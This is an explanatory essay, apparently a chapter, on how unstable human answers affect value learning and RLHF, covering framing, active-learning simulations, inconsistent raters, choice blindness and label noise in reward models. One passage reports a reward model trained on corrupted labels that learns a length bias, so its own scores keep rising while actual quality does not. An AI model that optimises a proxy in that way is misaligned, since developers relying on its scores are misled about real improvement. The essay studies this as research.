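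The system could check whether the answers fit its assumed error rate of 15%. At that rate, three or more dissenting answers out of ten would turn up about 18% of the time, so three wouldn't look suspicious, though thirty out of a hundred would. Raising the assumed error rate to 30% would lower the odds after ten answers only to about 30 to 1, when they should be even, because the system would still be assuming that errors are as likely in one direction as in the other.

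Wording usually shifts people's answers without fully determining them. Suppose that 85% of people who follow the first rule say yes to this question, and 55% of those who follow the second do. Seven yeses out of ten then slightly favour the second rule, by about 1.3 to 1. A system that ignored the wording would still be almost certain that people follow the first rule.

The same thing happens with ratings. If individual ratings scatter around the right value with standard deviation σ, and a shared frame moves all of them by b, the expected squared error of the average of n ratings is

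σ²/n + b²

If individual ratings scatter by 20 points and a shared frame shifts them all by 10, the typical error falls from about 22 points for one rating to about 10 for the average of a hundred. Asking more people will never bring it below 10, because averaging removes the random scatter but not the shared shift.

### Why informative questions are risky

Asking people questions is slow and expensive, so engineers often use *active learning*, in which the system tries to choose the most informative questions. A common method is to ask about the case nearest the system's current decision boundary, where its estimate of the person's rule is least certain.

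The system's boundary can differ from the person's, as in the example of the tank under cloud. But as the system learns, its boundary moves closer to hers, and the questions most informative to it become the ones she finds hardest to answer. Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers about kidney patients were least stable on such hard questions.

An error rate that is right for the average question may therefore be far too low for the questions the system selects. If a person answers a close question against her own rule 40% of the time, one "yes" raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.6. To become as confident as it was after three agreeing answers at a 15% error rate, the system would need thirteen more yeses than noes, which would take about 65 answers on average.

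Wording also has more influence on close cases. Under the noise formula from the discussion of constructed preferences, a frame that adds one unit to the appeal of "yes" raises the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 73% when the considerations are balanced. When they favour "no" by four units, the same frame raises it only from 2% to 5%.

Active learning also chooses each question based on earlier answers. If someone answers the first question on a whim, that answer helps determine the second question, and she may then try to be consistent with it, as people did after putting a price on hearing an unpleasant noise. If the order of cases also affects her judgment, her first answer helps determine which case she sees second, and that case then affects how she judges the third. Choosing questions at random would at least spread these influences more evenly.

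### Simulated people with unstable preferences

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulations to test how much such problems matter. Their simulated people compared pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list. In most of the simulations, each person gave every feature a fixed weight and chose the case with the higher weighted total. The system asked 5 to 50 questions, fitted its own weights to the answers, and predicted the person's choices on 1,000 new pairs. The researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

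They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. The *boundary method* selects the pair closest to the current boundary. The *Bayesian method* keeps track of many rules that could explain the answers so far, and selects the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about which rule is right. If every plausible rule predicts that a person is torn over some pair, the boundary method may well select it, while the Bayesian method will tend to skip it because her answer wouldn't help to tell the rules apart.

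In one set of simulations, simulated people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some dropped every feature except the most important one, as people might do to save effort. Others went from one feature to all of them, or switched to entirely new weights. In another set, the system assumed the wrong kind of rule. For example, the simulated person might follow if-then steps, or care more about a patient's dependents if the patient was young, while the system assumed that the person added up weighted features.

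The researchers also simulated two kinds of noise. *Response noise* adds a random error after the person has compared the totals, so it mainly affects close pairs. *Preference noise* gives her slightly different weights each time she answers. The results, compared with random questions, were roughly as follows:

| Problem | Boundary method | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| **Early change, 5 features** | Recovers slowly | Usually ahead again within 10 to 20 questions |
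| **Late change, 10 features** | No better, often worse | No better, often worse |
| **If-then rules** | No better with few features | Slightly better with many features |
| **Response noise** | Better only if noise is low | Better even if noise is high |
| **Preference noise** | About the same | About the same |

Before the change in preferences, both active methods were always more accurate than asking random questions. Afterwards, their accuracy suffered because they had chosen their questions using answers that no longer applied. They would probably recover if they could keep asking, but engineers use active learning when they can't ask many questions.

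Active learning therefore still does better than random questions when a person's preferences are fairly steady, the system is fitting the right kind of rule, and most of the noise comes from close calls. People judging kidney patients did waver mainly on close pairs, which is encouraging, but some of them also seemed to change their priorities between sessions. How well active learning would work on real people depends on how much of that change is genuine, and Keswani and colleagues say that finding out would require running the comparison on human participants.

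None of the simulations included a shared frame like the one that produced odds of 1,000 to 1 in the kidney example. Both kinds of noise were centred on zero, so they pushed answers one way as often as the other. The simulations may therefore make all three methods look safer than they are.

### Ratings of chatbots

Developers already train chatbots on people's judgments on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The standard method treats each verdict as a noisy measurement of a real difference in quality.

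Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these verdicts don't reflect any underlying preference. They sort ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (such as a rating from someone who misread the task) and genuine preferences. To tell these apart, they suggest asking the same question again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing answers to related questions. None of these checks would detect that two people understand a word differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will answer consistently and pass.

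The researchers applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which one person had rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as artifacts. They classed the remaining case, about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement, as a genuine but unsettled view.

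This classification relies heavily on the researchers' own judgment. They counted a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of any preference that somebody might have about the reply, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks were counted as non-attitudes. A person rating a whole conversation might also use the score for a greeting to express how she feels about the rest. Because the 44 cases were picked for being inconsistent, they can't show how common inconsistency is. The paper gives two figures for this, 20% and 55% of similar pairs in PRISM, apparently from different ways of counting the pairs.

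The other dataset is more like a collection of edge cases. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline requests, with nearly two-thirds of the set at the middle levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in it that they considered equivalent except for wording, and compared each person's two ratings:

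| Pair of requests | First average | Second average | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executives' education** | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% of people |
| **Finding flaws in an app** | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| **Overriding a reactor's safety systems** | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The last two pairs would affect a learning system very differently, even though they look equally unstable if we count only the people who changed their ratings a lot. On the app, people's changes nearly cancelled out, so the average rating was almost the same for both wordings. On the reactor, one person rated the first request 100 and the second 0, and the average differed by 15 points. Asking more people would not remove that difference.

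Some of these differences may be reasonable. The first request about the app comes from someone who wants to find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps, so a careful reader could think the second more dangerous. Nobody rated the same request twice, so we also can't tell how much the ratings would have varied if the wording hadn't changed.

### The verdicts that flipped

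Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifts average ratings by 13 points. If this is right, inconsistent raters are changing what chatbots learn to refuse.

But "inconsistent" here describes how a person rated different requests on the same theme, not whether she changed an answer. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping her ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how she will rate a request. They interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

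A person whose judgments are perfectly stable could still get a high ratio. She might rate a question about how schools store grades at 5 and a request to steal medical records at 95. Both concern privacy, so her ratings vary widely within the theme, but she has good reason to treat them differently and might give the same ratings next week. Someone who rates anything to do with privacy at 80 would count as much more consistent.

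This might also explain why the raters with lower ratios gave higher ratings, by 13 points on average. A person who reacts to the topic will find mild questions about alarming subjects more harmful than a person who looks at the details will. Ghafouri and colleagues see the gap as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, but it could equally exist because some people judge requests more finely than others.

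The sizes of the effects are also unclear. The 13 points are the difference between the more and the less consistent half of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half as much. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Of 150 requests, 17 is about 11%, but the published percentage probably combines both counts, which total 28, or 18.7%. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts on borderline requests, and that comparison would be needed to know how much inconsistency contributes.

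The evidence that wording shifted ratings of the reactor requests is better than the evidence about flipped verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Li and colleagues interpret the variation in the same dataset more favourably, as a sign that people have different values. Safety models adapted to an individual predicted that person's ratings better than general models did, which would be impossible if all the disagreement were random. But people's demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once the researchers allowed traits to interact. Most of the variation comes from differences between the requests, so these figures could never have been very high. As in any one-time survey, the ratings don't show whether a person's view is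 settled or wavering.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to far-fetched cases. Most people have asked or answered questions like those in PRISM, and PluriHarms was designed to contain close cases rather than strange ones. The greeting is neither strange nor difficult, and the person who gave it three different scores may have had no reason to prefer one number to another, which differs from being torn about a teleporter case.

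### People who don't notice a swapped choice

Other research tests how firmly people hold on to a choice they have just made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on *choice blindness*, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

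People can also fail to notice changes in their moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey that secretly reversed two of their answers. In the study, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people giving preferences for RLHF notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that usually showed only the response they had picked. In four of the 20 rounds, the page showed the other response instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

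The written explanations are more revealing than the 91%. AI models sorted them by content, and Wu checked the results. In 34.5% of the swapped rounds, the explanation still fitted the response the person had originally picked. In 21%, it clearly described the one shown in its place, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. People noticed the swap in the other 9%. So at least a third of the time, people seem to have remembered something about their real reasons. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found similar evidence in Argentina, where people were less confident about altered political answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change.

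How often people miss a swap also depends on the procedure. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of altered political answers in one experiment and 41% in another. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, they corrected 61%, though most thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The swaps in Wu's study were easy to miss because participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their explanations.

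Failing to notice a swap is also different from spontaneously changing an answer. In ordinary RLHF, nobody swaps people's choices, and the record keeps the response they first picked. People who don't object to a swap would corrupt the training data, as Wu argues they do, only if something had already altered the record. The experiment suggests that people aren't strongly attached to many of these choices, but it doesn't show how often they would choose differently the next day. Researchers can find that out only by asking again, as they did with the kidney patients.

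### Wrong labels on close pairs

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the recorded preferences in a public set of about 160,000 pairs of responses and training two small language models on the result. A reward model's *margin*, the difference between its scores for the preferred and the rejected response, is a useful measure of what it has learned. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when about 33% were wrong.

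A developer might not notice the effect of reversed labels in the usual test, which measures how often the reward model agrees with people about which of two responses is better. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's agreement by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

The damage depended greatly on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's ranking of the two responses switched in 40% of test pairs. When he reversed the 30% with the largest margins, it switched in only 23%. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, switched 44%. Wrong labels on the closest pairs were almost as harmful as random labels. The larger model showed the same pattern.

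If people waver mainly on close pairs, the greater harm from wrong labels on those pairs is bad news for RLHF. It is also somewhat surprising, because in the standard training method, a model that already has some idea of what people prefer adjusts most when a label strongly contradicts it. One might therefore expect wrong labels on clear pairs to do more harm. Wu suggests that most of what the model learns comes from the close pairs. It would be worth repeating the experiment on much larger models before relying on that explanation.

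Wu's test also introduced more errors than ordinary indecision would, because it reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs. If people tossed a coin on those pairs, about half of their labels would still be right, and only 15% of all labels would be wrong. Reversing nearly all of them would take something that consistently pushed people towards the response they like less, such as a very strong shared frame.

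In a last experiment, Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the winners with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were reversed, picking from more responses did not improve the winners' scores. But the corrupted model had learned to rank responses partly by length, and its own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at its scores would have thought the chatbot was improving.

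### What a wavering answer is still worth

Weak preferences still carry information. If a person gives the answer that fits her values only 60% of the time, and her errors are independent, the majority of a hundred answers will be right about 97% of the time. Asking her a hundred versions of the same question is impractical, but a system can combine her answers to many related questions.

Mistakes on close cases may also do little harm. If a person is nearly indifferent between two kidney patients, by her own standards it hardly matters which one the system picks. This is a good reason not to worry about every unstable answer, at least when the system only has to decide the case she was asked about.

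An edge-case query, by contrast, is meant to choose between rules that the system will apply elsewhere. Suppose the person wavers because she cares about both years of life and years of waiting, and the two patients happen to balance. If the system can choose only between the two simple rules, it may infer from a few answers that waiting doesn't matter to her. It could then give a kidney to a patient who would gain one more year of life than another who has waited ten years longer, a choice she would have rejected without hesitation.

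A system that allowed for a mixture of the two rules could learn a lot from the same wavering. If she is torn when one patient would gain ten more years of life and the other has waited five years longer, she seems to count a year of waiting as worth about two years of life. The point where she starts to hesitate shows how she weighs the two considerations, as long as the wording hasn't moved it. Such a point is much harder to find in the teleporter case, because there is no obvious way to offer her a little more memory in exchange for a little less body.

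## What a value learner could do with unstable answers

Suppose a value-learning system asks a woman whether a perfect simulation of a happy life counts as a happy life. A computer would reproduce everything that goes on in a happy person's mind from birth to death, without a living body. The question is useful because the system's data about ordinary people fit both "happy minds are good" and "happy living people are good". She says yes. A month later she reads the same question worded differently and says no. How the system should treat these two answers depends on what it will use them for.

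### What an answer is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that people's ratings can play in training a chatbot. On the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. On the *evidence* model, ratings are evidence about something else, such as a fact (whether a dose of medicine is correct) or a community's views (whether people find a word offensive). On the *authority* model, raters have the standing to decide, so a developer who thinks their answer is mistaken still has a reason to act on it.

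Coyne finds all three models in published work, usually adopted without explicit defence. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about edge cases in a chat room, and tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That year, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as the evidence model. A method called jury learning comes closer to the authority model, because it makes the developer choose which groups should determine a label, and in what proportions.

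On the extension model, a rater who wavers is making mistakes about what the designers think, and the designers can overrule her. This works only if the designers have a settled view. If they would also answer the simulation question differently next week, their raters have no fixed view to copy.

On the evidence model, instability is measurement error. Even random errors can distort a survey of a community's views. If 80% of people lean towards yes and everyone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, only 68% will say yes in a single survey (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A researcher who has measured how often people contradict themselves can correct for this.

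On the authority model, a value learner has to determine which answer is binding. An election result stands even if some voters would have chosen differently the next day, because fair rules fixed when and how they voted. Slanted wording is unfair on this model, like printing one candidate's name at the top of every ballot. A change of mind is easier to handle because a later decision can replace an earlier one, but this gives a great deal of power to whoever decides when to stop asking.

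Coyne doubts that a lone rater has any authority over how a system treats everyone else, but thinks a random or representative group might have some. The woman could still have authority over her own life, including over whether anyone may simulate her mind after she dies.

Coyne also argues that the evidence model is wrong for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the answer. It is unclear whether the simulation question is of this kind, partly because it combines two questions. One is whether the simulated person would feel anything, which is presumably a matter of fact, though few respondents have any evidence about it. The other is whether those feelings would matter as much as a living person's. The woman may have answered the first question one month and the second the next. Coyne's recommendation to split ratings into parts and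 choose a model for each fits this case well.

Vague instructions can cause similar trouble. Raters may not know whether to apply company policy, their own views or their community's. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why they often disagree. A single rater could also switch between these standards from day to day, in which case clearer instructions would remove some of the instability.

Once the question is clear, a system still has to turn unstable answers into something it can act on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises approaches that treat human preferences as basic. These approaches assume, among other things, that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a single *utility function*, which gives every outcome a numerical score, can represent those preferences. If the woman's answer depends on the wording, it is not obvious what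 score a simulated life should get.

### Asking again in several ways

The simplest response is to ask the question in several versions and pool the answers. Suppose the system asks many people about the simulation and gives each of them one of four versions at random. Two wordings are equally accurate, and each follows one of two other questions. The percentages who say yes, which are invented, are:

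| | After a question about a brain implant | After a question about a video game |
|---|---|---|
| **"Every thought and feeling of a happy life"** | 80% | 60% |
| **"A happy life with no living body"** | 50% | 30% |

The average is 55%, but a system that had used only the top-left version would have recorded 80%. The design also shows the size of each influence. Changing the wording moves the answers by 30 points, and changing the previous question moves them by 20.

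If there is a right value to find and version i shifts the answers by bᵢ, the pooled answer from a large number of people is off by the average shift:

error = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_k) / k

When a value learner combines answers to several wordings of a question, shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Asking more people a single version can't do this. The system doesn't need to know why a wording shifts answers, as long as it includes others that shift them the opposite way.

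Averaging works better for order than for wording. Three cases can come in only six orders, so a system can use them all, but nobody can list every accurate wording of a question. Suppose the designers add a third wording, "a row of servers goes through the same states as a happy brain", and 30% say yes to it after one of the two earlier questions and 20% after the other. The average over all six versions falls to 45%, which reverses the majority. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by adding accurate wordings that favour it.

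An average can also hide what people think. Pooling the two wordings of the disease problem puts support for the certain outcome at 47%, which looks like an even split, even though each wording produced a clear majority, in opposite directions. If the wordings only add error around a fixed preference, 47% may be a fair estimate of it. But if each wording brings different considerations to mind, the average reflects a person's real balance of them only when the wordings happen to bring them up in the right proportions.

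Pooling is even harder with only one respondent, because her first answer may influence the rest, as suggested payments influenced answers about the unpleasant noise. The system could instead show her the different wordings side by side and ask for a single judgment. She could then reject a description she finds misleading. She might still be torn, as Knobe says he is about the disease problem, and the system would then need a way to handle a question she can't answer.

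### Leaving the case open

The woman's values may not settle whether a simulated life counts, just as a will that leaves "all my letters" to a niece may not settle who gets the emails, however carefully the lawyers read it. Her wavering would then accurately reflect her values, and the system should avoid letting much depend on the question.

Recording her wavering as a probability would not achieve this. Suppose the system can either give a thousand living people happy lives or run a million happy simulations. If it assigns a probability of 0.55 to a simulated life counting as much as an ordinary one, the simulations are worth 550,000 happy lives on average. Even at a probability of 0.01, they would be worth 10,000, ten times as much as the alternative. A system that maximised the average would run the simulations in both cases, so all the good it did would depend on a question she could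 not answer. "Open" therefore has to be a separate verdict with its own rule, such as choosing only plans that are good whichever way the question is settled. Helping the living people passes this test, but running the simulations does not, because it may do no good at all.

Some alignment researchers have debated whether a concept needs an answer for every case, using the example of a system that reports whether a diamond is still in its vault. One side imagined a method that learns from cases people can judge and then safely answers at least one case they can't. If developers added each new answer to the training data and repeated the process, the method might eventually cover every case. These researchers were suspicious of that result because the right way to extend a concept to very unfamiliar situations depends on what people use it for, and the training data contained no information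 about that.

A critic replied that the argument assumes a true boundary covering every case. If someone takes the diamond apart atom by atom and puts it back together, the system can classify the result as ambiguous and search for a plan that keeps the diamond clearly safe.

The other side answered with a hypothetical surgical plan that turns a dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can't live on any food on Earth. Nobody would mind the same change to a diamond, so a system that is supposed to stop before "healthy" becomes ambiguous already has to know a lot about what people want for their dogs.

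The critic seems right that a concept need not cover every case. But the dog example shows how hard it is to tell where the clear cases end, and unstable answers would not always reveal where. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would look at the dog after the operation and call it healthy every time. Someone could likewise keep answering "yes" about the simulation because they picture an ordinary person on a screen.

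In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that difficulty should be treated as information. They object that developers often filter out examples on which raters disagree, which removes the cases where values conflict. They want systems to look for conflicting objectives, disagreement among the people affected, and missing information. Depending on what it finds, a system might ask for clarification, present several positions, decline to answer, or pass the case to people accountable for the decision.

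In a pilot test, Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts of this kind. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably, or 27.2% if partial successes count. They offer this as a demonstration, not a benchmark. It suggests that chatbots rarely respond this way, but it doesn't show that people are better off when they do. A system that looked only for these signals could also miss a person who contradicts herself, because it would have to ask her more than once to find out.

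A value learner cannot always leave a case open. If someone has already started a million simulations, switching them off and paying to keep them running are both decisions. A hospital with one kidney must also choose a patient, but it could toss a coin if the two candidates are nearly equal by the woman's own standards. Her wavering about the simulations may look the same in the data, but switching them off would either end a million happy lives or just save some electricity, depending on which view is right.

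### Asking what people would say after reflection

A person who wavers now might reach a settled answer if she thought long enough, and the system could try to predict that answer. The philosopher John Rawls described such a process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her judgments about cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. He started from considered judgments, leaving out those that people make hesitantly or when upset. The woman's first reactions to the simulation would therefore count for little. She might instead start from clear cases, such as pain in people and animals, conclude that feelings matter because of how they feel, and apply this principle to the computer.

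In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for the whole of humanity, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act on those wishes where they agreed with each other.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has described how a system might combine one person's conflicting preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises his method. The system starts from *partial preferences*, which are simple comparisons of the form "A is better than B", each tied to the picture of the world the person had in mind. It sorts them by level, with preferences about the world below *meta-preferences* (preferences about what to prefer), and then combines them from the top down into a utility function.

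Suppose the woman has a preference of weight 2 for counting any happy mind and a preference of weight 3 for counting only living people. On these weights alone, the simulation doesn't count. But she also wishes her moral views didn't depend on what a mind is made of. If the system doubles the weight of the first preference for this reason, that preference outweighs the second by 4 to 3, and the simulation counts.

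Armstrong recognises that a question can create a preference. He would use short hypothetical questions that avoid putting people in unusual states of mind, and would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious. Both precautions make sense if people construct their answers. But meta-preferences also come from answers to questions, and the order of earlier cases can sway even philosophers' views on general principles. If the woman had just read about a robot that cheats its owner, she might have wished for something else, which would have made the total come out the other way.

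One critic of Armstrong's plan raised a problem much like the simulation question. He valued happy experiences but could not tell which physical systems had them, and he doubted that standard machine learning could work this out from his partial preferences. Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to an earlier stage of the method, which connects a person's concepts to things in the world. That division is reasonable, but the answer to the simulation question may depend almost entirely on the earlier stage.

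The best reason for relying on reflection is that people already treat their first reactions as fallible. The participant in the kidney interviews who changed an answer about working hours had a reason for the change. A system that kept the first answer would keep one the participant had rejected, and pooling the two answers would be little better.

But reflection may lead to different conclusions depending on the route it takes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without any false statement or error of logic. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal process of reflection includes reading it. She would say no beforehand, but if she read it, she would be glad she had. Her later approval proves little, since a brainwashed person might also approve of what happened to her. Knowing everything about both routes may not settle the choice either,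 because facts alone may not determine what she should value.

Something similar could happen with the simulation. After a year of talking to simulated people, she might come to regard them as friends whose lives obviously count, whereas after a year of nursing the sick, she might conclude that a life needs a body. In either case, she could understand the other view and still think it mistaken.

One hope is that most routes lead to the same answers, and Carlsmith allows that they could on many questions. A decent person, for example, is very unlikely to end up wanting to torture cats, however her thinking develops. A system could predict the results of many routes and act only where they agree. If they disagree, it would have to leave the case open or pick a route.

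Nobody can check these predictions against a person's final judgments, because nobody has finished reflecting. The available evidence concerns very mild reflection, which did not reduce order effects even in philosophers. One researcher sympathetic to Armstrong's approach accepts that once the designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to compare the result with. If so, choosing the procedure is partly a decision about what the person values, and someone needs the authority to make it.

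### Shaping the question or the respondent

A developer can try to get people to answer the way the system assumes they do, instead of working around unstable answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A *preference model* is an assumption about how people turn what they value into choices, and the researchers tried to move people towards one of two main models. Under one, people prefer the stretch of driving that earns more points, and under the other, they prefer the stretch with better decisions.

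Judging a path by the points earned so far can give a different answer from judging the decisions made along it. Suppose each move loses one point, a coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns fifty. On one path, the car makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. On the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing, for a total of −3. The first path has earned more points so far, but it leaves the car six moves further from the goal than the second path does, so the car will finish four points behind. A system that assumes people judge by points when they are judging decisions will learn the wrong values from their choices.

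The researchers taught all the participants what moves, coins and the goal were worth. They then compared the choices of ordinary participants with those of people who had received some further help. The table shows whether the help produced a statistically significant shift towards the intended model:

| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards points | Towards decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
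| **Displayed each path's score on the model** | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| **Taught people to calculate the score** | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **Taught this, then changed to another game** | 10 | Yes | No |
| **Changed only the question** | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

The researchers usually asked, "Which path do you prefer?" To direct attention to points, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to direct it to decisions, they asked which "reflects better decision-making". The failure in the new game may be due to tiredness, since calculating the quality of decisions was hard work. There was also less room for improvement, because people without training already judged paths largely by the decisions.

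In most comparisons, a system trained on the shifted choices learned to drive nearly perfectly more often. It did worse in one comparison, after people had learned to calculate points. Most groups had nine or ten people, so the results are only a sign that such methods can work.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to control the effect of a question. The researchers added tunnels that sent the car to a random place, and asked people which path they would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider both the points earned and where the car ended up. These changes did not significantly shift people toward doing so, but they significantly increased people's tendency to judge the decisions.

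Even so, choosing a question for its known effects seems better than assuming that the usual question has none. People may also adjust their answers without the developer influencing them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

The researchers could check that the training helped because they knew what everything in the game was worth. They changed how people expressed values they had just learned, and could compare the result with those values. They also excluded the answer "can't tell", which is harmless in a game with a correct score but would remove some of the most important answers about the simulation.

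A simulated life has no such score. If a developer taught respondents to add up happy experiences wherever they occur, they might say yes to the simulation every time, however the question was worded. That would show only that they had learned the rule. To check, the developer could teach a second group that only living people count. If both groups became equally consistent, the consistency must have come from the teaching. The developer could also wait some months and see whether one group kept to its rule better than the other.

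Whether this sort of training is legitimate depends on what the answers are for. On the extension model it is legitimate, because raters are supposed to apply the designers' rule. On the authority model it defeats the purpose. Coyne argues that calibrating raters with worked examples suppresses the independence that gives them authority. On the evidence model, training is useful if it makes people better judges of the question. A course on brains and computers might help them judge whether a simulated person would feel anything, but a course in adding up experiences would only give them the developer's answer to whether those feelings count.
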